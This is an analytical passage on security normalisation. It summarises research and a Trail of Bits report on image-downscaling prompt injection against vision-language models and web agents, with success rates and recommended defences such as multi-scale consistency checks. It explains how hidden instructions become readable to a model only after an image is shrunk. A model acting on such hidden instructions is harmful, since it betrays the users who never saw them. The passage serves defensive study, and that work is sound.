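A mismatch between the original and shrunken versions of an image can also affect AI models that read pictures and follow instructions. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated images with a hidden written instruction. The attack counted as successful if a model failed to read the text at 512 by 512 pixels but could read it after the image shrank to 64 by 64. It succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average across four commercial models. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels and 6.85% at 224 by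 224, so the effect depends on shrinking the image a great deal. In a separate test, web-browsing agents acted on the hidden instruction only about 4% of the time.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes similar weaknesses in several AI products, where users saw the full-size picture but the model received a reduced one. The company advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if they have to shrink an image, to show the user the version that the model receives. It also warns against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable.

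This advice supports a general rule that whoever or whatever acts on an input should receive the same normalised version that the classifier judged. Traffic normalisers followed this rule by sending the same cleaned-up traffic to the monitor and the victim. A website breaks it by checking a reduced photograph and then publishing the original. If the site published the reduced photograph instead, a picture hidden in the original would be visible to visitors as well as to the classifier, so an attacker could no longer show them different pictures. The classifier could still be wrong about the picture.

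The rule is easy to follow for some text. A forum can strip invisible characters, replace look-alike ones, check the result and publish exactly what it checked. The rule is less practical for photographs that people want to see at full size. A system can instead compare several sizes of the image and reject it if their content differs. One such check, by Zhao and colleagues, reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the matching clean images.

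The rule is impossible to follow for a program that must run as submitted. The classifier's version may be just a list of system calls or 1,536 scrambled bytes, which can't be run. Even when the normaliser produces working code, running that code instead of the original is safe only if every rewrite preserves what the program does, and many published rewrites do not. Nasr and colleagues also found that the recipient's computer can interpret the original file by different rules from the scanner's, so a file that the scanner mistakes for another type may still open normally.
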